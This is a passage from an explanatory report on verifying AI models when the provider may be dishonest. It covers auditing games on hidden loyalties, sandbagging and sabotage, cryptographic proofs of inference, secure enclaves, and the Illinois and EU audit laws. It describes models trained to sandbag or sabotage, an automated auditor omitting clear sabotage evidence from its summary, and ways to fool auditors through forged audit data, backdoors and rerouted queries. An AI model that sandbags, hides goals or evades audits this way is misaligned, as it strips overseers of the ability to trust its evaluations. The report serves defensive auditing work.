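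In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that needed white-box access did worse on average than this tool, and one of them, which was supposed to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

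White-box access may still have been valuable in these tests, because the agent often had the right evidence and misread it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that stronger ones have since surpassed. The result does show that white-box access is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. The best input-output tools also aren't available to everyone, since they require control over the exact text the model receives, and a hosted service may accept only normal chat messages.

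How the researchers had trained a model affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. One of the 14 behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often failed to reveal it.

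The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compares the set-up to a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. In 160 person-hours, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, they classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging, to which the opposing team had given odd but harmless habits. In another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

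In a fourth experiment, the auditors did much better because the models were not trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone found only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left those examples out when it summarised about 2,100 conversations.

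| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game, three teams | Weights and training data | All three found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues' game, one team | Queries only | Did not find it |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Varied prompts outside the chat format | 58% of runs succeeded |
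| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Queries and internal activity, without training | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus further training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A human reviewing an automated audit | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the hidden behaviours differed in difficulty and the experiments used different measures of success. In every experiment, the auditors also knew they were examining the right model, which a dishonest provider would not guarantee.

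Taylor and colleagues found a remedy that works without identifying which models are sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging, but evaluators don't need that proof to measure what a model can do. A secret loyalty is harder to train away this way, because the auditor would need examples of correct behaviour in the situations where the loyalty appears, which the auditor is still trying to discover.

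## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware: what a certificate guarantees

Unlike the auditors in the auditing games, people who query a hosted model don't know whether they are examining the right model, and the provider usually won't share the weights so they can check. Cryptography can bind a provider to one model without requiring it to reveal the model. But a mathematically sound certificate can still prove less than customers think.

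### Binding a provider to a secret model

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate. Customers want to know whether the company still uses the model that the auditor checked. The company can satisfy both in three steps:

1. **Commit to the model.** The company adds a long random string to the file of weights, computes a short digital fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. This is a commitment. It is binding, because the company can't feasibly find a second model with the same fingerprint, and hiding, because nobody can work out the weights from it. Without the random string, anyone who suspected the company of using a particular public model could compute that model's fingerprint and compare.
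2. **Prove a property on audit data.** The company gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "the model behind this commitment is right on at least 95% of these cases". The proof reveals nothing else about the model. If it is valid, the auditor can sign the commitment.
3. **Prove each answer.** When a customer submits a claim, the company returns its decision with another proof, which shows that the model behind the signed commitment reached this decision on this claim.

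Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives *C*. Repeating this in the ordinary way means multiplying a trillion pairs of numbers. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 300 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, and proof systems for them extend random checks to the whole computation and mask the numbers so that the checker doesn't learn them.

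Testing from outside assumes that users get the system the auditor tested, that the provider treats the auditor like any other user, that the test inputs cover the behaviour that matters, and that nothing changes afterwards. The table shows which of these four assumptions each step guarantees.

| Step | Assumptions it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the model | None alone, but it fixes which model the later proofs are about | The provider can answer with a different model |
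| Prove a property on audit data | None, although the auditor can now trust the score | The audit data may not cover the behaviour that matters |
| Prove each answer | Users get the tested system, the auditor gets the same treatment, and nothing changes afterwards | Customers may not check the proofs, or the provider may change something the commitment doesn't cover |

Unlike Godinot and colleagues' oblivious audit protocol, which binds the provider only to a table of answers, these steps bind it to the model that produces the answers. The auditor also has to publish the commitment it approved, or the provider could give each customer a valid proof about a different model.

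The scope of the commitment matters as much as the proof. If xAI had committed only to Grok's weights, the person who edited the system prompt in May 2025 could have done so without invalidating any proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing each token. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proving which version of a model is running would help its developer detect tampering by insiders. Such a proof would also let users check whether an outside evaluation still applies to the model they are using.

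### Certified at 99%, right less than 30% of the time

Luck and colleagues found that a provider can complete all three steps honestly with a terrible model, as long as it sees the audit data before it commits. The insurance company wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit. It builds its training data as follows:

1. It includes every audit case with the correct answer.
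2. Around each audit case, it adds slightly altered copies, moving one number at a time up or down by a tiny amount, and labels all of them "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, until the tree fits all this data perfectly.

The resulting tree provably approves only claims that are almost identical to one of the audit cases. It gets a perfect score in the audit and denies nearly everyone afterwards.

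Storing the audit answers in a list would have been a simpler way to pass the accuracy test, but an auditor might also demand a proof that the company trained the model by a standard procedure, which a stored list could not provide. The forged dataset passes both tests because the company did run the standard procedure on it. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-features backdoor also gets past a proof of training, by manipulating the random numbers used in training instead of the data.

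In experiments on six standard datasets, the attack produced models with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and, in one case, less than 30% on new data from the same source, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to give wrong answers outside the audit, to show that the two scores can be almost independent. In a version aimed at fairness audits, the model gave random answers on the audit data and decided all other cases by sex. The gap between the sexes was close to zero in the audit and close to the maximum of 1 afterwards.

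The company can make the forged training data harder for an auditor to detect by adding more copies of the real audit cases until the averages match. Datasets forged this way regularly passed two common statistical tests. The attack also worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit data. The proofs and main experiments concern decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But a large neural network can also memorise a thousand cases, so there is little reason to expect it to be immune.

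Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack, and three resisted it. The other three did not specify when the provider sees the audit data, but proposed using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. The cryptography in the vulnerable schemes correctly proved a model's score on a particular dataset. However, the provider could know this dataset before fixing its model, so the score gave no evidence of how the model would perform on other data. Volkswagen had the same advantage in emissions tests, because regulators published the speed schedule.

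### Commit first, then draw the test

The fix is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of cases. The provider then proves its score on that sample. It can't adapt the model to the questions because it committed before seeing them.

This order also lets the auditor use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy over all the cases of the relevant kind, and *p̂* its accuracy on *n* fresh, independently drawn ones. Then for any margin *δ*,

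P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>.

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side should be 0.05. Solving for the margin gives

*δ* = √(ln(40) / 2*n*).

With *n* = 10,000, this is √(3.689/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so a score on 10,000 fresh cases is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 0.43 points with 100,000. A similar calculation works for fairness. With 5,000 fresh cases from each of two groups, the measured difference between their approval rates is within about 2.7 points of the true difference.

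The inequality holds for any type of model, whether or not the provider is honest, but only if the model is fixed before anyone draws the sample. In the insurance example, the company chose the model to suit the sample, so *p̂* could be 99% while *p* was below 30%.

Luck and colleagues include the margin in the pass mark. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and allows a margin of 2 points. The model passes if it gets at most 7% of 10,000 fresh cases wrong. A model whose true error rate is 5% or less will then almost always pass, and one whose true error rate is above 9% will almost always fail. The chance of either mistake is at most 2e<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.07%. Halving the margin to 1 point would take 40,000 cases.

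That 0.07% applies to a single attempt. If a company could submit 1,000 bad models, each against a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 49%. Auditors therefore need to limit or count the attempts, as critics of LMArena wanted the site to do with private variants.

The auditor also usually needs fresh data for each new version of the model, because the provider learns the audit cases during the proof. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering new data regularly, hiding the data from the provider with further cryptography, or auditing continuously on customers' real queries. Each case also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's, and for insurance claims somebody has to work that answer out. The sample must come from the same population as the real cases, because a model that passes on last year's claims from one region may do badly on this year's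 claims from another.

Some properties don't fit this pattern. Differential privacy guarantees that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data, but a company can weaken this guarantee by including a person's record many times. There is no audit dataset to refresh, because the problem lies in the training data, which the company chooses. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their record so that the company can't pass off copies as different people, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

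### What it costs to prove an answer

A certified model protects customers only if the provider keeps using it, so the third step requires a proof with every answer. For large language models, such proofs were infeasible until recently. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights.

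On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names two threats it could address: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the output on its way to the user. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the following figures:

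| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor with 24 CPU cores |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Proving compared with ordinary serving, per graphics processor | About 72 times the work, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

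This is practical for an important decision, but not for every chat message. The proof is thousands of times larger than the text, and few people would wait 17 seconds to check each reply. But if a provider proved one request in 7,200, a 72-fold overhead would add only about 1% to its computing work. Longer conversations will probably take more computation per token. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, points out that at 1,024 tokens the model spends little of its computation on attention, the part that relates each token to the earlier ones and grows fastest with length.

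The proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one that answers. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which graphics processors round differently depending on the hardware and the order of operations. Song notes that full proof systems, including FlashProve, avoid this problem by proving a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The two versions can give different answers, especially in long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tested proofs on models with up to 70 billion weights, acknowledges that a commitment to the whole-number version cannot certify that this version behaves like the original. In its experiments, the two agreed only after the researchers stored some intermediate values more precisely. If the auditor tested the original and the proofs concern the whole-number version, customers need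 separate evidence that the two behave alike.

Software errors are another risk. The FlashProve team proved the security of its protocol in the proof-checking language Lean and wrote a faster checking program for daily use, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, and somebody still has to compare them by hand.

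### Checking only some of the answers

Because proofs take so much computation, several designs check only a random sample of the provider's work. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider first commits to the full-precision version of its model. For each answer, it stores some internal values, about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, and sends the user a commitment to them. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer until it has an answer and the commitment, then reveals its role and demands a proof. As in Luck and colleagues' repair, the provider has to commit to its record before it knows whether anyone will test it.

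Rounding makes an exact match impossible, so the proof measures distance instead. The full-precision model processes the same tokens that the server chose, and the proof reports how far its probabilities were from the server's at each step. With Llama3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of steps when the server ran the model honestly at 16 bits. This rose to 1.7% when the server used 8-bit arithmetic, and to 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-weight version. A long run of large distances therefore suggests cheating.

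The auditor may need far more than the thirty or so queries that would be enough if every dishonest answer were recognisable. A single answer from an 8-bit copy usually looks normal, and in the experiments the test flagged as few as 1.3% of them. *IMMACULATE* cautiously assumes 1%. Each audited query then exposes the server with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and a 95% chance of at least one flag takes

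ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 queries.

Whole-model substitution is easier to catch. The test flagged at least 42% of substituted answers, at which rate about 70 queries would be enough.

In practice, the auditor would want to tolerate an occasional false alarm. If it audits 3,000 queries a day and acts only on a fourth flag, as *IMMACULATE* proposes, it catches the server using an 8-bit copy on about 35% of days. Detection is slower than the 95% figure suggests, but the server's chance of going undetected for a month is about two in a million.

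Storing the values reduced an honest server's output by no more than 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary answers. This step ran inside protected Intel hardware, so the proofs weren't zero-knowledge proofs. A cryptographic version wouldn't rely on that hardware but would need more computation.

*IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. That fits a host trying to save money, but it excludes most of the attacks that insiders or politically motivated providers might want to carry out. If a server tampers with one answer in 10,000, then by the same calculation the auditor would need about three million queries. *IMMACULATE* also explicitly excludes servers willing to use extra computing power to cheat. Because the auditor reveals itself after each query, the provider can learn which accounts and kinds of questions to watch for, so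 the auditor will need a steady supply of new accounts and questions.

Song's design takes samples within each answer. The provider records the whole computation as it happens, without changing how it serves the model, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces of it were correct. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic frauds, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect the whole answer and would exceed even the default limits. But Song also lists small changes to the output among the things the design doesn't protect against. Deleting the word "not" from medical advice, for example, changes only one token.

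### Secure hardware

Trusted execution environments require less computation than cryptographic proofs. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. The hardware also holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses this key to sign an attestation, a certificate containing the fingerprints of the software it has loaded.

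Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and produces an attestation. The provider and the auditor each check that its fingerprints match the published ones.
2. The provider encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the audit program and the test questions. Neither sees the other's material.
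3. The enclave runs the audit and releases a single score. A new attestation links the score to the hashes (fingerprints) of the model, the audit program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
4. To serve users, another enclave loads the model, computes its hash and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.
5. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the log.

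A user can confirm, without seeing the weights, that the audited model wrote a particular answer. Anyone can also rebuild the public software image from its source code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the certificate.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts each. Because memory was limited, they had to use a 4-bit copy of the model.

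| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit copy | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores without an enclave, 4-bit copy | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, mostly because ordinary processors are very slow at running language models. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor without the enclave. Using the enclave required renting a machine at twice the price, but the enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Newer graphics processors have their own protected modes. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with such hardware, and *IMMACULATE* cites a measurement of about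 20% on Nvidia's H100. Either overhead would be far smaller than FlashProve's.

When a model is too large for an enclave, the design lets the provider audit a compressed copy and deploy the original. An attestation shows that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, though the two set-ups also had different limits on input length.

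Hiding the questions inside the enclave could solve the fresh-data problem, because the provider wouldn't learn them even after the audit. The auditor could then reuse them, although many repeated scores might gradually reveal information about them. The prototype lacks this protection because it used public benchmarks. A provider could have trained on those questions beforehand, and the enclave would still have certified the inflated score.

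The main weakness of secure hardware is that everyone has to trust its maker. If the maker signed a false attestation, or someone extracted the secret key, users would have no way to tell. In the prototype, Amazon both designs the protected hardware and operates the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on other makers' enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where data sits in memory. Many such attacks require control of the machine, so they are a particular concern when the suspect is the company that hosts the model. Running the audit on two makers' hardware would help, because faking a score would then require defeating both, but it would also create a second place from which the model or the questions could leak.

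Companies already sell language models on protected hardware, mainly to keep prompts private. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and writes that OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique. A warning about relying on it came the same month. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watched for attempts to use them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. This doesn't establish that anyone broke into the hardware, since prompts can also leak before they reach it. An attestation covers only the protected machine, so a user who goes through a reseller needs to know whether the prompt was encrypted all the way to that machine.

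### What a certified model can still do

Both proofs and enclaves can show that the certified model produced an answer, but they add nothing to what the audit showed about the model's quality. An audit of average accuracy reveals almost nothing about rare behaviour. A backdoor that one in a million ordinary inputs would trigger lowers average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, while the margin of error with 10,000 fresh cases is 1.4 points. The provider could commit to a model with such a backdoor, or with one triggered by a digital signature, and still earn a valid certificate when the audit questions are honestly chosen at random.

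Even if a model gets all 10,000 fresh cases right, the auditor can only be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. The controlling party could choose which customers receive the wrong answers this bound still allows, and the proof attached to each of those answers would be valid because the certified model produced it.

A certificate also covers only the property that the auditor tested. A certificate of accuracy on everyday questions would not have ruled out the narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models. An auditor could certify that a model shows no particular loyalty in conversations designed to bring it out, but would first have to guess whom the model might be loyal to.

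Certificates are more useful once someone has found a bad answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could show a regulator an attested answer as evidence that the audit missed something, or that the operator of a self-driving car could prove after an accident which model had been driving. The provider then can't plausibly blame a reseller or a different version. If an investigator orders the provider to reveal the model behind its commitment, it can't hand over a different one, because the fingerprint wouldn't match. But it could refuse, or claim to have deleted the weights, unless the law required it to keep them and give investigators access.

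## What access auditors get in law and in proposals

An auditor who wants more than a provider's answers needs either the provider's consent or a law that compels the provider to cooperate. Until recently, auditors of advanced AI models relied almost entirely on consent. Illinois and the European Union now have laws that compel some cooperation, but these laws work best against careless companies, and a company determined to deceive its auditor would still have ways to do it.

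### The case for opening the model

Casper and colleagues argue that input-output access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, for several reasons. Tests miss rare failures, and a developer can prepare for known questions. Auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a service refuses a dangerous request, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked a request that the model would have answered. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

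With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each tiny change to an input would affect the answer, and keep changing the input in whichever direction brings a failure closer. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate these effects from queries. The simplest method changes one number in the image at a time, so a single step for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 150,000 queries, compared with one calculation for an auditor with the weights. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing white-box attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

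White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. Test conversations can reveal this behavior but can't rule it out. If no program could infer the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this, because it can't adapt to information that isn't represented in that activity. The auditor would still have to rule out that the program was too weak to detect the information.

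Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. If they can read the developer's test results, they can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Training data can reveal where a problem came from, and records of decisions can show whether the developer knew about it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is a survey of techniques. The later auditing games only partly support its conclusion, since deeper access helped some auditors much more than others. Even an auditor with access to the weights would not find some cryptographic backdoors.

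### Disclosures that an auditor can't check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, agree that auditors need to know more about the models they test. But they warn that each further disclosure an auditor relies on gives the provider another opportunity for manipulation. Auditors usually work from outside because they have no choice, but input-output testing works on any model, whatever its design. A white-box method has to fit a particular design, and the auditor may have to adapt it whenever the provider changes the model.

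An auditor who is told that the bank's model is a single credit-score threshold can find that threshold with about ten questions. Suppose the bank also secretly rejects everyone from one district. If none of the ten questions involves that district, the answers will match the bank's description, and the auditor will certify a model that the bank doesn't use. An auditor who had been told nothing would have had to test many randomly chosen applicants, and might have noticed the rejections.

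Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that auditors should assume as little as possible about a model, and that any assumptions they do make should be backed by outside powers, such as a legal right to inspect data on the company's servers. Their short opinion piece doesn't detail how such inspections would work.

An auditor who receives a model's weights can check them by running the model and comparing its answers with those of the public service, and certified computation could make this check much more exact. Training data are harder to verify, because a company can hand over a cleaned-up dataset and the auditor would have to establish that the model was trained on it. An employee's account of why the company released a model may be impossible to verify without other witnesses or records.

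Casper and colleagues focus on how much an auditor can learn from genuine material, while Le Merrer and Trédan focus on whether the material is genuine. If a law gave auditors white-box access without letting them confirm which model customers use, they could examine a model more thoroughly, but it might not be the one customers use.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about the access they give auditors. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and knowledge of training methods is valuable to competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, notes that at least two of them have already had research secrets stolen. Privacy law can restrict who may see training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some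 technical information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Companies also have less defensible reasons to limit auditors' access. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit can expose weak performance or poor risk management, which may damage a developer's reputation or make it legally liable. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

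The risk of leaks is manageable, in their view. Auditors could send their analysis programs to the developer's servers and receive only the results, so the weights would stay on those servers. They could develop these programs on a mock model first. Where this is too restrictive, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Auditors may be a smaller risk than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

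These safeguards protect the company from the auditor, but some of them make it easier for the company to deceive the auditor. If the company runs the auditor's programs on its own servers, it can read them and run them on a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend secure testing environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. They mention a trial, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, of testing that protects both sides. It used protected Nvidia processors and involved only small systems not in public use.

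### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of leading AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Companies that only resell or host other developers' models are exempt, as are banks with ordinary loan models.

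From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight or a case where it helps someone make a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the developer tests for such risks, manages its internal use of models, and prevents insiders and outsiders from tampering with unreleased weights.

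The auditor is therefore checking the company against its own framework, which works only if the framework makes claims that someone can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company that promises to "assess risks carefully" will pass more easily than one that promises a particular test with a particular pass mark.

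The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. It doesn't mention access to models or weights. An auditor could argue that checking the developer's reported test results requires running the model, but the developer could reply that its records are enough. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report has to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor tested models or only read documents.

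The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, which the Illinois law doesn't require.

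The state may see less than the auditor. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either agency asks to see the report, the developer may still remove trade secrets and security details. The law exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

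### False statements and whistleblowers

The Illinois law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition isn't limited to public statements, so it seems to cover lies to an auditor. It is less clear whether it covers a company that says nothing and sends the auditor's queries to a safer model. A court might regard the rerouting as a misleading statement about risk management, but the law doesn't specifically ban audit manipulation.

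A large developer that makes a false statement, fails to have the audit done or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue of just over $500 million. Only the attorney general can sue. False information in a separate annual filing, which lists the company's owners and contact details, carries a penalty of $1,000 for each day the company leaves it uncorrected.

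Insiders may be the most likely to know that an audit was rigged. Illinois bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who runs the servers and notices that auditors are getting a different model might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law may still apply.

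The law largely follows two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 has almost the same ban on false statements, and its whistleblower protections cover the same narrow group of employees. New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

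### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested aren't enough. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

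Source code shows how a company's software trains or runs a model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The weights probably fall under "other technical means", though Article 92 doesn't name them. If the Commission used an API, it would depend on the provider's servers. The Commission must explain the purpose of its request and set a deadline, so the provider knows who is asking and has time to prepare, much as Meta prepared its Ad Library for regulators' searches. The Commission could protect itself with canaries it had collected beforehand as an anonymous customer.

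A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, so these fines are a much stronger deterrent than those in Illinois.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which asks developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

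### Four levels of assurance

Neither law specifies how far an auditor should trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose stating this openly, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They borrow financial auditing's distinction between unintentional error and deliberate fraud. Audits at the two lower levels can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
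|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of one system, with some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, extensive documents and staff interviews, over months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
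| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and staff, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

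At AAL-2, the auditor compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, which should catch a careless mix-up or a crude substitution. AAL-3 would reveal most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

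One of the main tools at the higher levels is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with what its records say it used. Suppose a company has 50,000 processors, which supply 36 million processor-hours in a 30-day month. If its records of training and serving models account for only 30 million, the auditor has to find out how the other 6 million were used, since they would be enough to run an undisclosed model on about 8,300 processors all month. The calculation fails if the company has hidden some of its processors or falsified their logs. AAL-4 would therefore add tamper-evident logs and surprise visits to data centres, and auditors would take apart some of the hardware to look for tampering. Several independent teams would do the checking, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

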